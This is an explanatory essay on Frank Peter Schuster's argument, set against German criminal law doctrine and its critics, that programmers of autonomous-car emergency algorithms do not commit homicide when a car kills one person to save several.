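# Frank Peter Schuster on emergency algorithms and dilemma situations in autonomous driving

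## What does German criminal law say about killing one person to save several?

An emergency algorithm (*Notstandsalgorithmus*) is a pre-programmed rule that determines how a vehicle acts when it can no longer avoid harming someone. In a dilemma situation, every option kills or injures a person. Frank Peter Schuster, a German professor of criminal law, has asked since 2016 whether the people who write such rules commit homicide if the car kills one person to save many. He argues that they do not, provided the rule lowers everyone's risk at the time of programming. In his view, the death is then not legally attributable to the programmers, so there is no offence for them to justify or excuse.

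Schuster holds the chair of international criminal law, criminal procedure, and economic and tax criminal law at the Universität Würzburg. He first presented the argument at a technology law conference in Munich in May 2016, in slides entitled *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* (2016), "the dilemma problem from the car makers' point of view". The talk became a chapter in Hilgendorf (2017), *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, a volume of conference papers. In it Schuster replies to his colleague Jan Joerden, who, by Schuster's summary, would in case of doubt let the car continue and kill whoever is in front of it. The same year he published "Notstandsalgorithmen beim autonomen Fahrzeug" in the journal *Recht Automobil Wirtschaft*, and in 2019 an article on the criminal liability of manufacturers in *Deutsches Autorecht*. His main statement in English is Schuster (2023),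 *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, in *Criminal Law Forum*, which discusses both driverless cars and the shortage of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. He became more confident of the argument over these years. In 2016 he ended by asking whether a lower risk for everyone rules out attributing the death to the programmer. In 2017 he called this a conceivable approach, and by 2023 he was defending it as his own position.

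In his chapter for Hilgendorf, Schuster writes that if a developer deliberately programs a car to run over a cyclist rather than a group of small children, a prosecutor could consider a manslaughter charge under § 212 of the Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, StGB), which can mean several years in prison. Many German scholars would judge the developer by the strict rules that apply to a person who diverts a train from a large group onto a small one.

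### Offence, wrongfulness and blame

German lawyers examine criminal liability in three steps. They first ask whether the conduct meets the statutory definition of the offence. This covers the actor's intention and the objective side of the offence, meaning its outward elements, including whether the harm can be attributed to the actor. They then ask whether the act was wrongful. An act that meets the definition is normally unlawful, but a justification makes it lawful. Finally, they ask whether the actor is to blame. An excuse removes the blame, but the act remains unlawful.

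The step at which the case fails may hardly matter to the accused, since failure at any of them ends in acquittal, but it matters a great deal to the victim. A person must tolerate a justified attack but may resist one that is merely excused, and others may help. Schuster uses this difference to test whether a proposed defence has been placed at the right step. If the law justified diverting a train onto a track worker, the worker would have no right to use force to stop the person at the lever, but would keep that right if the law only excused the act.

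The distinction also explains why Germany has two statutory rules on necessity, while the American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal codes, has a single "choice of evils" defence. German law recognises two unwritten defences as well.

### Necessity and colliding duties

Justifying necessity (§ 34 StGB) makes an act lawful if there is a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest, no milder means would avert it, the protected interest substantially outweighs the injured one, and the act is an adequate means of averting the danger. In his Freiburg lecture notes, *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, Hefendehl (2023) gives the example of a rescuer who breaks the speed limit to save a critically injured person. The added risk to other road users is usually smaller than the risk to the patient.

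A danger is "present" if it may turn into harm at any moment, even if the harm could still be some way off. In a case that reached the Federal Court of Justice in 1979, a stranger had repeatedly entered a couple's home at night and escaped each time. The husband finally shot the fleeing intruder in the buttock. Hefendehl sees a continuing danger to the couple's liberty and considers the shot justified. However, someone who relies on § 34 must use any available way of escape and fetch any help within reach, which is a stricter requirement than in self-defence.

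Most difficulties arise in weighing the interests. Persons normally come before property, so a person may damage a public object to prevent an injury. Scholars disagree about when one interest "substantially" outweighs another. Hefendehl thinks it is enough that it does so clearly and beyond doubt, while others require a markedly greater interest. Even on his more generous reading, the defence soon reaches its limits in traffic. He discusses a driver who notices that he is going the wrong way on a busy motorway and turns round in the middle of it. Many people's lives and limbs are at stake on both sides, so nobody can establish that one side substantially outweighs the other.

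Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, criticizes the debate over driverless cars for concentrating on this balance of interests and barely discussing the other conditions, including a present danger that could not otherwise be averted. The criticism has some merit, since a programmer works long before any particular person is in danger.

Excusing necessity (§ 35 StGB) can apply even to a killing, but only if the person acted to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or someone else close to them. The textbook example is the Plank of Carneades, in which two shipwrecked people reach for a floating board that can carry only one, and one kills the other to get it. German law treats the killing as unlawful but the killer as free of blame. Schuster attributes this leniency to the extreme mental pressure and to the saving of a life, which makes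 the wrong somewhat smaller than in an ordinary homicide. The excuse does not apply if the person could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because they caused it.

An English court took a different approach in the *Mignonette* case of 1884. After about twenty days adrift in a lifeboat without food, the captain of a lost yacht killed the ship's boy, who may already have been dying, so that the survivors could eat him. The court sentenced the offenders to death, but they received a pardon after six months in prison. Schuster notes that lawyers in England and Wales still treat the decision as authoritative.

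Under § 35, a driver who swerves into a crowd to escape a sudden, deadly obstacle acts unlawfully but goes unpunished. Schuster doubts that many such cases will reach the courts, because drivers in an emergency mostly react by reflex and have no time to weigh their options.

Neither provision covers a person who kills a few strangers to save many other strangers. Section 34 does not apply because it would require weighing lives, and § 35 does not apply because nobody close to the actor is in danger. Most scholars accept a supra-legal excusing necessity for such cases, meaning an excuse that no statute contains. The standard example of where it might apply is a railway worker who sends a train into a few colleagues to save a full carriage of passengers.

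The collision of duties is also unwritten, but German courts have recognised it since a decision of the Imperial Court of Justice in 1890 and apply it regularly. It applies when someone has two equal duties and can fulfil only one. If a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, the rescuer may choose whom to save, and the other's death is not a crime. Schuster later gives the example of a hospital with two free ventilators and five equally urgent patients who arrive together. The doctor may decide by prospects of recovery, or even by lot.

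Most scholars classify this defence as a justification, while a minority call it an excuse. If it were only an excuse, the doctor would be acting unlawfully towards the patients left without a ventilator, and their relatives could in principle use force to have them treated first. Schuster would go further than the majority and deny that there is an offence at all. He relies on the Roman maxim that nobody is bound to do the impossible, and adds that the three untreated patients die of their illness, not from the doctor's actions. He admits that the classification makes little difference in the hospital, because the doctor goes free either way. It matters when he tries to extend the defence to programmers, who face several prohibitions at once rather than several duties to help.

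### The switchman and the trolley

German lawyers test all this against a case that the criminal law scholar Hans Welzel published in 1951. A positioning error has sent a freight train toward a full, stationary passenger train. A switchman sees the danger and diverts the freight train onto a siding, where it kills a group of track workers.

In 1915 Josef Kohler had already described a similar case, in which a motorist could no longer stop in time and could only steer left or right, and the people ahead could not step aside. He opposed punishment. English-speaking readers know the problem from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who discussed a runaway tram in 1967, and from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who developed the case further in 1985. In the familiar version, the tram will hit five people unless someone redirects it to a track with one person on it. In another, the only way to save the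 five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Foot did not cite Welzel, and Schuster says nobody knows whether she had heard of his example.

The two cases have the same structure, but philosophers mostly ask whether diverting the tram is permissible, while German criminal lawyers also ask whether the person at the lever can be punished. A lawyer can hold that diverting the tram is forbidden and still conclude that the person cannot be punished for it.

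Welzel's switchman knowingly causes the workers' deaths, so his act meets the definition of the offence. The danger is present and he has no less harmful way to avert it, as § 34 requires, but the defence fails at the weighing of interests. German courts and most scholars hold that lives cannot be weighed by number, so twenty do not outweigh three, or even one. Lives cannot be weighed by quality either, so the switchman may not sacrifice a frail old man for a strong young one, or a mentally ill person for a Nobel Prize winner. If the siding had held a herd of sheep instead, § 34 would easily have justified him. Hefendehl also finds no justification where the siding holds a single worker, or where a doctor takes a patient with a 30 per cent chance of survival off the only ventilator to give it to one with a 70 per cent chance.

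The collision of duties does not justify the switchman's act either. He has a duty to help the passengers and a duty not to kill the workers, but on the prevailing view the prohibition on killing takes precedence. At the level of blame, § 35 applies only if someone close to him, such as a daughter, is on the passenger train. Otherwise he depends on the supra-legal excuse.

American law may be more open than German law to weighing lives against each other. Schuster reads the Model Penal Code as not ruling this out from the outset, unlike the older common law tradition.

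### How firm is the supra-legal excuse?

An excuse for killing one person to save several is less firmly established in German criminal law than its support among scholars suggests. The courts have come closest to accepting one in the trials over the Nazi "euthanasia" killings. In 1940 and 1941 the regime murdered mentally ill people in six killing centres with gas chambers, and hospitals and nursing homes had to report their patients. After the war, doctors who had cooperated claimed that they had given up a few patients to prevent the murder of all the others. They said the regime would have replaced them with more willing helpers if they had refused.

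In many of these trials the supposed dilemma turned out to be a lie. Where the judges could not rule out a real conflict, some higher courts spared the doctors. The Supreme Court for the British Zone did so in two judgments of 1949, but on a "personal" ground for exemption from punishment. Such an exemption waives the penalty but leaves the act blameworthy, unlike the excuse that scholars have in mind, which removes the blame. Schuster adds in his chapter for Hilgendorf that acquittal was by no means the rule, and that the courts sometimes assumed a conflict on rather doubtful facts. According to Schuster, the Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court since 1950, has made no such decision. He concludes that the preconditions of the excuse are largely unclear and that no court has yet expressly recognised it.

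A few scholars wanted to treat the doctors as justified, not merely excused. Their reasoning, as Hefendehl reports it, applies when people are in danger together and the one who dies would have died anyway. He puts in the same group the mountaineer who cuts the rope on a fallen companion because otherwise both will fall. These scholars say the law cannot forbid someone to reduce an otherwise unavoidable evil. The prevailing view, however, is that even killing a doomed person shortens a life on one's own authority, and that exceptions would weaken the absolute protection of life. Whoever is right, the argument does not justify Welzel's switchman, because the track workers were in no danger until he moved the switch.

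All this gives a car company little protection. Its programmers would have to rely on an excuse that the courts have never clearly granted, and they write their code at a desk, without the mental pressure that makes such excuses plausible.

### The hijacked aircraft

In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a case of the same kind on a much larger scale. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the German legislature had authorised the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane that terrorists were about to use as a weapon, for example against a high-rise building or a nuclear power station. The court declared the authorisation void, holding that killing the innocent people on board violated their right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The court limited this reasoning to people who had no part in the hijacking.

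Most criminal law scholars consider the ruling decisive for § 34 as well. If parliament may not permit the killing of innocent passengers to save people on the ground, a general rule on necessity can hardly permit it either. Some scholars, including Volker Erb and Till Zimmermann, disagree and think such a killing could be justified when only one side has any chance of rescue, as when the passengers will die whatever the pilot does.

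The judges expressly left open how criminal law should treat a pilot who fires without authority, so the ruling does not settle whether such a pilot could claim the supra-legal excuse. Schuster names the shooting of a hijacked plane as a possible future precedent for that excuse.

Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* puts a fighter pilot on trial for shooting down a full Lufthansa plane before it can crash into a packed football stadium. When German television showed the film version in October 2016, 86.9 per cent of those who voted chose acquittal. Schuster cites the vote as part of the continuing debate, but it is hard to interpret because viewers could choose only between guilty and not guilty. The result doesn't show whether they thought the pilot had acted rightly or only that he did not deserve prison, a distinction that matters to German lawyers.

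### Three arguments behind the verdict

Schuster reduces the German solution of the switchman case to three arguments, numbered here as in the 2023 article. The 2016 slides and the 2017 chapter reverse the order of the last two.

1. Every human life has the same rank, and nobody can express its worth in numbers. No one has to sacrifice themselves for one or several others.
2. Acting weighs more heavily than omitting. Even the rescue of a great many people cannot make up for the active killing of one, and prohibitions come before commands to help.
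3. A secured legal position enjoys more protection than a mere prospect of rescue. The workers on the siding were safe, while the passengers could only hope that someone would change the switch.

In support, Schuster borrows an example from Thomson. A healthy person has a heart, lungs, two kidneys and a liver, enough to save five dying patients. If only the number of lives saved mattered, the law could force that person to die for the five. He thinks that not even the most committed utilitarian would defend such a duty, and that it would plainly violate human dignity.

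The equal rank of lives cannot settle the switchman case by itself. If all lives count the same and nobody may add them up, the workers' deaths are neither better nor worse than the passengers'. Yet German law forbids the switchman to kill the workers and allows him to let the passengers die. Schuster argued in 2017 that this preference needs its own justification, which he found in the priority of prohibitions over duties to help and in the protection of people who are already safe.

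These two grounds usually lead to the same result, so it is hard to tell which one decides a case. One of Schuster's hospital examples separates them. An 83-year-old man is on the last ventilator when a 35-year-old father of two arrives with much better chances. Switching off the machine looks like an act, and so a forbidden killing, but it can also be described as ceasing to treat. A ventilator could even be built to stop unless someone presses a button every hour, and then the doctor would only have to do nothing. Schuster does not believe that guilt can depend on such a detail. He would protect the older man in either case, because a patient on a ventilator is no longer competing for one, much like a passenger who has found a seat in a lifeboat.

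He suspects that the same thought decided Welzel's case, and that the distinction between acting and not acting mattered less than lawyers tend to assume. The workers were safe only because they happened to be on the other track, but the switchman still had no right to take that safety from them. A programmer writing an emergency algorithm, however, does not yet know where anyone will be.

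## Why does Schuster think a programmer is not in the switchman's position?

Several German criminal lawyers think that the programmer is in the same position as the switchman. Jan Joerden, Armin Engländer, Volker Erb, and Günther Sander with Jörg Hollering hold that nobody may program a car to steer into an uninvolved pedestrian, even if this would save more people. They start from the rules for human drivers, which Schuster, citing Engländer, illustrates with a full school bus that suddenly meets an obstacle. The collision would kill everyone on board, and the driver can prevent it only by running over a pedestrian on the pavement. The law may excuse the driver for doing so, but it does not justify the act. These lawyers conclude that a manufacturer must not build a car that does automatically what the bus driver may not do.

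### The case against swerving

Joerden sets out the argument at length in his chapter for Hilgendorf. A car with five people in it rolls out of a garage exit into the path of a driverless car, which can no longer stop in time. The driverless car could turn onto the footpath, but it would then kill a child playing there. Joerden concludes that the program must keep the car on its course, even though the five will die.

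He checks this result by asking who could lawfully interfere. If a human driver turned towards the child, a marksman who saw it could lawfully stop the driver. The child's father could lawfully use force against the driverless car. The five people in the other car would have no right to save themselves by sacrificing the child, even if they could. It would be odd if a programmer were allowed to do this for them.

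Joerden's principle is that nobody should improve their position in an emergency at someone else's expense, however many people are on each side. He changes Welzel's case so that five people are on the train and five on the siding. A switchman who only counted lives could then choose either track, but German law still requires him to leave the switch alone. Joerden is unsure only when the numbers are extremely far apart. He doubts that a defence minister could justify letting a hijacked plane hit a nuclear power station, and suggests that the ban on weighing lives may be a rule for peacetime. That rule would clearly cover a road accident with five people on one side.

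He also objects to how the law would change. If carmakers simply install such algorithms, programmers will in effect decide which principles apply in an emergency before anyone has debated them. Liane Wörner made a similar point in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("the switchman 4.0") in 2019. Programmers apply the law rather than make it. Only parliament could permit sacrificing a few people to save many. It tried once, for hijacked aircraft, but the Constitutional Court struck down the law.

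In a passage that Mitsch quotes, Erb objects that the balance of interests also depends on who is responsible for the danger, and that no sensor or computer will ever be able to judge this. He calls the idea that computers could assess such situations legally "completely utopian". Computers have become much better at legal reasoning since he wrote this in 2017, but a car in an emergency has only a fraction of a second to decide and cannot detect much of what matters. The criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, whom Mitsch also quotes, gives the example of a man in the road who may be drunk, a heart attack victim or a police officer on duty.

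Engländer allows one exception to the ban, under which the car may kill another road user to save its own user if that other person caused the danger. Mitsch replies that Engländer simply assumes the car can recognise who caused it.

Sander and Hollering take the strongest position. Mitsch understands them as warning against approving driverless cars too quickly, while Wörner reads them as opposing the use of such cars altogether, because no program can resolve a dilemma situation satisfactorily.

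### Why a programmer might face a homicide charge

After a fatal road accident, prosecutors usually consider negligent killing. A programmer who writes an emergency algorithm may face the much graver charge of intentional homicide (§ 212 StGB), because they wrote it for cases in which someone dies. In German law, a person kills intentionally if they regard a death as possible and accept it, even if they do not want it and it is unlikely. Joerden thinks that someone who programs the car to turn onto the footpath meets this standard, and Schuster finds it hard to deny. Mitsch reports that Sander and Hollering even consider murder (§ 211 StGB).

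It is less clear who the main offender would be and when the offence would begin. Joerden suggests that the buyer who uses the car might be the perpetrator and the programmer only an accessory. Mitsch found no discussion of attempted manslaughter in the literature and asks why. If writing the rule is the act that kills, the programmer may have begun the offence long before any accident, perhaps by helping to produce the control system. Taking the switchman comparison literally would then have the awkward consequence that prosecutors had a case against the developers of cars that had never hurt anyone.

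The excuses that might protect the switchman from punishment don't apply well to the programmer. Schuster told an audience in 2016 that they were not an adequate solution for the car industry, because the programmer faces no acute predicament when writing the program. The statutory excuse in § 35 also fails because the programmer is protecting strangers. Joerden adds that even if a court were willing to grant an excuse in advance, the programmer would still have a duty to write a lawful program.

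Schuster notes that Engländer nevertheless considers an excuse possible. It would probably have to be the supra-legal excuse, since § 35 is unlikely to apply. A calm programmer cannot plead mental pressure but can point to the lives the car saves. A court might accept this, although it would have to extend an already uncertain excuse to someone who lacks half of the usual grounds for it. Wörner rejects the idea entirely.

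### Is driving straight on an omission?

Schuster argues that the comparison with the switchman fails before the question of excuse arises. He asks whether each of the three arguments behind the German verdict still holds when someone writes code. He fully accepts the first, that every life has equal rank, so he does not defend the swerve by claiming that five lives are worth more than one.

The second argument gives acting more weight than omitting, and Schuster sees a clear difference here between a human driver and a programmer. The driver can brake, leave the steering wheel as it is and let fate take its course. The programmer has no such option, since someone must specify in advance what the car does. An instruction to brake without steering is as much an instruction as one to brake and turn right. The programmer therefore acts whichever he chooses, and if someone dies, his act contributed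 to the death. The priority of not killing over rescuing then no longer favours either instruction.

Joerden and Wörner describe the same code differently. For Joerden, a program that lets the car run on into the five people kills them by omission, because it fails to steer away. Wörner points out that a programmer can save people in the car's path only by giving the car commands, such as "brake" or "swerve". To spare the mother and child beside the road in her example, he only has to omit the command to swerve. On her account, a duty to rescue still conflicts with a prohibition on killing, as in Welzel's case, and the prohibition takes precedence.

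Their description is plausible for a car on a straight street with one possible evasive manoeuvre. It is less convincing for a system that someone has programmed for every conceivable case, because keeping the wheel still is then one of several settings. Schuster is right that the programmer cannot claim to have done nothing. But a lawyer could accept this and still distinguish between leaving people in a danger they already face and directing the car at someone who faces none. That distinction depends on the victims' position, so the second argument cannot settle the question alone.

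### The alternatives to a programmed choice

Schuster also considers how a manufacturer might avoid the choice by having the car hand control back to a human when a crash is imminent. This would appeal to the manufacturer legally, because the decision would pass to a person under real pressure, whom the law may excuse. Schuster objects that the human would usually have too little time to make a meaningful decision, so the handover would make matters worse.

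Another proposal is to let a random generator decide. Schuster objects that a computer cannot produce truly random numbers by itself and always needs an external process, such as a physical one. This difficulty is minor, since by his own account an external process would solve it. His better objection is that random decisions are no better than the unpredictable reactions of a frightened driver.

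Joerden also rejects random choice, but for a different reason. He would accept a lottery between two patients who need the same donor heart, because giving it to either would be lawful. In his footpath case only one option is lawful, and he compares using a random generator there to letting one decide whether a car drives through town at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour. His objection therefore depends on his view that swerving is unlawful. Wörner reports that Weigend, who thinks the programmer faces two equal prohibitions, would permit a random choice.

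The opponents want the car to brake and carry on straight ahead, no matter how many people are in front of it. Schuster doubts that "straight ahead" has a fixed meaning. On a bend, the car could follow the curve of its lane or let centrifugal force carry it into the field, so it has no natural route that it would take if nobody interfered.

A manufacturer could remove the uncertainty by defining the default as "brake and stay in lane". The example of the bend shows that somebody has to choose the default, which supports Schuster's claim that the programmer acts in every case. It does not show that such a rule would be unworkable.

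### Who is safe when the code is written?

The third argument is that people who are already safe deserve protection against those who merely hope for rescue. Schuster replies that nobody is in either position yet when the car is programmed. The same person may later be the lone pedestrian the car runs over or one of the group it spares. In the 2016 slides he states flatly that there are no secured positions yet. He is more careful in the 2017 chapter, where he calls the situation "less clear" than on the railway and the roles "usually" hard to foresee. By 2023 he had dropped these reservations.

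Schuster thinks that programmers are in the same position as the doctor in one of his two hospital cases, who has two ventilators for five patients who arrive together. None of the five has a prior claim, and the law gives no definite criterion for choosing between them. Similarly, no potential victim is ahead of another when the programmers decide. In the other hospital case, an 83-year-old already has his place on the ventilator when a younger man arrives.

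The parallel is imperfect because the five patients are already in danger, and those who get no ventilator die of their illness, whereas the pedestrian on the pavement is healthy until the car arrives. At the moment of the crash, the pedestrian seems much more like the 83-year-old, who has stopped looking for another hospital because he relies on the place he has. People on a pavement similarly rely on cars staying off it.

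Schuster bases his answer on when the programmer acts. Criminal law judges an act as of the time it is committed, and the developer has no control over the car at the time of the accident. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already argued similarly in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016). In a passage that Joerden quotes, they say that one must judge a decision under uncertainty by what the person knew at the time, not by information that became available only later. When the programmer decides, it is still open who will die and who will live.

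Joerden replies that someone who plants a time bomb cannot plead that they did not know who would be passing when it went off. If they accepted that a person would die, they are guilty of intentional homicide. The example rules out any defence that relies only on the victim's anonymity. A bomb makes everyone less safe, however, while Schuster has in mind a rule that lowers everyone's risk. That difference in risk, rather than how early the programmer acts, distinguishes the programmer from the bomber.

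The law on hijacked aircraft poses a similar difficulty. The Constitutional Court held that it violated the passengers' rights, even though Parliament passed it before any particular hijacking and without knowing who would be on board. Evidently, a general rule can wrong people in advance, even if no one yet knows who they will be.

The victims are also not entirely unknown to the programmer. A rule that sends the car onto the pavement whenever more people are on the road identifies its victims by where they stand, which is outside the car's path, where they would have remained unhurt. Schuster's hospital example shows why this matters. Suppose an engineer programs a ventilator to switch itself off whenever a patient with better chances arrives. When the engineer writes that rule, no patient is connected to the machine and nobody holds a secured place. If the time of programming were decisive,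 the rule would be unobjectionable, even though it would do to the 83-year-old what Schuster forbids the doctor to do.

It is also uncertain whether everyone has the same chance of being in either role. A person who walks everywhere and rarely rides in a car will be on the pavement more often than in the group on the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin treat the possibility of a higher risk for certain groups as one of their central problems. Joerden praises their candour about it, but thinks their discussion shows how messy the trade-offs become when one tries to reduce risk in a way that is fair to all.

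Because the programming is done before any accident, the programmer has not singled out a particular person, as the switchman did with the track workers. But this timing also counts against the programmer, who faces neither the mental pressure that an excuse normally requires nor, as Mitsch observes, a present danger. It also leaves open whether the child's father may still use force against the car when it turns onto the footpath. If he may, the child has kept a protected position, and Schuster needs a further reason why the programmer is not responsible for violating it.

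Schuster's argument is less contested when everyone the car could hit is already in danger, as in Kohler's 1915 example of a motorist who could only choose which of the people ahead to hit. Wörner notes that the prevailing view would still forbid this choice. But she thinks a program designed to avoid collisions and reduce danger generally might justify allowing it, because no bystander who was safe would be put in danger.

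## On what legal ground would the programmer escape punishment?

Even if the programmer is not in the switchman's position, they have still written an instruction that later causes a death, and a court would need a reason not to call this homicide. Schuster argues that programmers face a collision of prohibitions, because every version of the code may kill someone and the law cannot demand the impossible. He links this to a second argument, that programmers stay within the permitted risk of road traffic if their code lowers everyone's risk ex ante.

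### When every option is forbidden

The collision of duties normally protects people who cannot give all the help they owe. In his chapter for Hilgendorf, Schuster points to the allocation of donor livers, for which a committee writes the rules in advance. In 2015, 1,233 seriously ill people were waiting for a liver, but only 730 were available. The German Transplantation Act names prospects of success, urgency and equal opportunity as the criteria, and guidelines from the German Medical Association fill in the details. Many patients never receive an organ, yet Schuster thinks nobody would consider prosecuting the committee. He would like to treat programmers of emergency algorithms the same way. He admits, however, that denying someone an organ is an omission, while programming a deadly algorithm is potentially killing by action.

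To fill this gap, Schuster extends the defence to collisions of prohibitions. Some scholars consider such collisions logically impossible. They cite the German jurist, mathematician and philosopher Christian Wolff (1679–1754), who wrote that prohibitions never collide. A person can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing.

Schuster agrees that real conflicts between prohibitions are rare, because they normally leave some course of action open, but he gives some exceptions. If the authorities reroute traffic so that four one-way streets all lead into the same crossing, a driver who arrives there has no lawful way out, and Schuster thinks the driver may leave by going the wrong way down one of them. In a mass panic, such as the one at the Loveparade festival in 2010, the crowd may push someone forward so that they must tread on one of two people lying on the ground.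 The pilot of a crashing plane may only be able to choose which of two buildings to hit. Schuster calls such a situation a "norm trap" and argues that the law cannot forbid every option to a person who has to do something.

The one-way streets are the weakest example, since the driver could obey the law by staying at the crossing, and Schuster himself finds the other two more fitting. The pilot has no such option, but if the plane is already heading for the busier building and the pilot turns it towards the quieter one, the case looks just like Welzel's. The example therefore helps Schuster only if the plane has no set course, and the same is true of the car. If driving straight on is an omission, as Joerden and Wörner think, only one prohibition applies and there is no collision of prohibitions.

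### Could the programmer simply refuse?

Schuster concedes that his comparison fails at one point, because the person in the crowd and the pilot have to act, while a programmer could decline to work on emergency algorithms. He answers that refusing would gain nothing. In his 2016 slides, he gave the consequence of refusal as 3,475 deaths a year on German roads, the figure for 2015. In 2023 he used the figures for 2021, which were 2,562 deaths in Germany and 42,915 in the United States, and attributed 88 per cent of accidents to human misconduct. In his chapter for Hilgendorf, he adds that other countries might develop the technology instead, as the German car industry fears.

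These numbers are a good reason to build driverless cars, but they do not show that the cars should swerve into bystanders. Most of the benefit would come from cars not getting tired, drunk or distracted, and a car that always braked and stayed in its lane would provide that too. Schuster can reply that somebody has to write the rule for that car too, and that a programmer who refuses only leaves the choice to a colleague.

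Even if the prohibitions do collide, this gives no reason to spare the larger group. The defence would let a programmer facing equal prohibitions choose freely between them. Because Schuster does not count lives, the defence alone would also cover a rule that steers the car into five people to spare one. His preference for saving more people comes from the argument about risk.

### Permitted risk and conditional intent

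German criminal lawyers attribute a death to someone who helped to cause it only if that person also created a danger of which the law disapproves. A car manufacturer can never rule out that one of its cars will kill someone, but society accepts this danger, and Schuster treats the sale and use of licensed vehicles as a permitted risk. He relies on the doctrine of social adequacy, under which conduct within the normal social order is not a wrong, even if it appears to fit the definition of a crime. People may take a risk if every average citizen would agree to it for the sake of greater freedom and in the hope of being spared the harm.

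Lawyers mostly use permitted risk in cases of negligence, where it limits the care that someone owes. It is harder to apply to emergency algorithms because, in Schuster's view, the programmer accepts a possible death and so acts with conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), which counts as acting intentionally. Someone who sees the same danger but hopes that it will not happen is only negligent. The maker of an ordinary car can hope that nobody dies, but a programmer writes an emergency algorithm precisely for the case in which someone does, even while hoping that the car never needs it.

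Schuster nevertheless thinks that the risk can be a permitted one, because the code reduces the danger the car poses to everyone. The switchman's decision was plainly bad for the track workers when he made it, but when the programmer decides, each member of society is better off if cars spare larger groups, since fewer victims overall means a smaller chance of being one of them. If this is right, the programmer's intention does not matter, because homicide requires an attributable death as well as an intention, and here the death is not attributable.

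Schuster compares the algorithm to a seat belt. Wearing one can be a disadvantage in about 1 per cent of accidents, such as when the car catches fire or falls into water, but experts assume that it cuts the risk of fatal injury by at least half. The duty to wear a belt therefore makes sense, even though it will harm a few people. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the rare harm from a belt falls on the person it usually protects, while an emergency algorithm can shift a danger from the people on the road to someone on the pavement.

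Schuster also has to explain why the victim is not a mere tool for saving others, since that would violate human dignity. He adopts a point from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, which compares such programming to a vaccination campaign. Vaccines protect people from disease but may seriously harm a few of them. Similarly, each person is not only a means but also a purpose of the programming. For Schuster, this distinguishes the car's victim, whom the rule was also meant to protect, from the track workers or airline passengers, who die purely for others.

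### Does everyone benefit?

Suppose a car will kill five people in its path unless it swerves and kills one person beside it. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5/6 risk of dying if the car drives on and a 1/6 risk if it swerves. That person would prefer the swerve out of self-interest and need not believe that five lives are worth more than one.

The result changes if the chances are unequal. Let *p* be the chance that a person involved in such an accident is one of the five. The person's risk of death is then *p* if the car drives on and 1 − *p* if it swerves, so swerving lowers the risk only for people whose *p* is above one half. Someone who mostly walks alone might be the lone pedestrian in six out of ten such accidents and part of the group in four. The rule raises this person's risk from 4/10 to 6/10.

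Such people make up less than a third of the population if everyone is equally likely to be involved in an accident of this kind. Only one of the six people in each accident is the lone pedestrian, so if a third of the population were in that position in half of their accidents, nobody else would ever be in it. But Schuster claims that every member of society benefits from the rule, and a lower number of deaths does not prove this. Whether everyone benefits depends on how evenly people share the two roles, which is a question about traffic that cannot be settled by legal argument.

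Schuster could defend swerving to save groups, because he compares the new risk with the one society has accepted so far. In a hypothetical case, human drivers kill ten in a million habitual walkers each year, driverless cars that stay in their lane would kill three, and driverless cars that swerve to save groups would kill four. The walkers are safer than today under either rule, but swerving kills one more of them per million each year. If today's traffic is the baseline, Schuster's claim is plausible. However, that baseline could also excuse almost any unfair rule, as long as each group ended up a little safer than before. Schuster himself rejects programs that favour the young, the old or one sex by putting others at higher risk. A habitual walker could object to the swerve on similar grounds.

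The argument could also justify too much. The six people could instead be five dying patients and a healthy person whose organs would save them. If nobody knew in advance which of them would be the healthy one, a rule allowing surgeons to take the organs would also reduce each person's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6. Schuster regards such a rule as a clear violation of human dignity, so a lower ex ante risk cannot be enough to make a killing lawful.

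Schuster therefore also needs the collision of prohibitions. The surgeon can leave the healthy person alone without killing anyone, and a fighter pilot can leave the hijacked plane alone, but on Schuster's view the programmer has no such option. His 2023 conclusion therefore covers only programmers who reduce the accepted risk and have no better choice because their duties conflict. If Joerden and Wörner are right that driving straight on is an omission, the programmer no longer differs from the surgeon and the pilot in this way. Schuster then has to rely on the claim that the rule also exists for the victim's sake, but the healthy person could say the same of a general rule on organs.

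### Why there is no offence to justify

Schuster could have treated the collision of prohibitions as a justification, as most scholars do with the collision of duties. In his chapter for Hilgendorf, he gives a reason to go further and deny that the objective side of the offence is met. He thinks it would be wrong to call someone an unlawful attacker because a crowd made them tread on a person lying on the ground. Whether that person has to put up with it, as they would if the act were justified, is a separate question. If the objective side is missing, a court can clear the actor without approving of the injury. Schuster applies the same reasoning to programmers.

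Others reach a similar result on different legal grounds. Weigend (2017), in *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?*, also starts from colliding duties but, by Schuster's account, treats the collision as a justification. The programmer escapes punishment either way, but a justification would normally oblige the pedestrian to tolerate being hit. Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers agree with Schuster that writing any instruction counts as an act, and Mitsch lists them among the supporters of permitted risk. Schuster also counts Gless and Janal (2016) among those who agree with him, though they use a different legal construction.

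Hilgendorf also relies on permitted risk, but discusses it as a matter of negligence, as does Susanne Beck, a criminal lawyer in Hanover, in the same volume. Beck looks mainly at the decision to make, sell or use a car that may one day face a dilemma situation. Everyone involved can foresee that such situations will occur, but nobody can foresee the particular accident. If liability required foresight of the particular accident, hardly anyone would be liable, and if general foresight were enough, nobody could build the cars. Beck therefore uses permitted risk to set the limit of liability. In her view, that limit should depend during the test phase on who benefits, how well each person can control the car, and whether they have used every means of reducing the danger.

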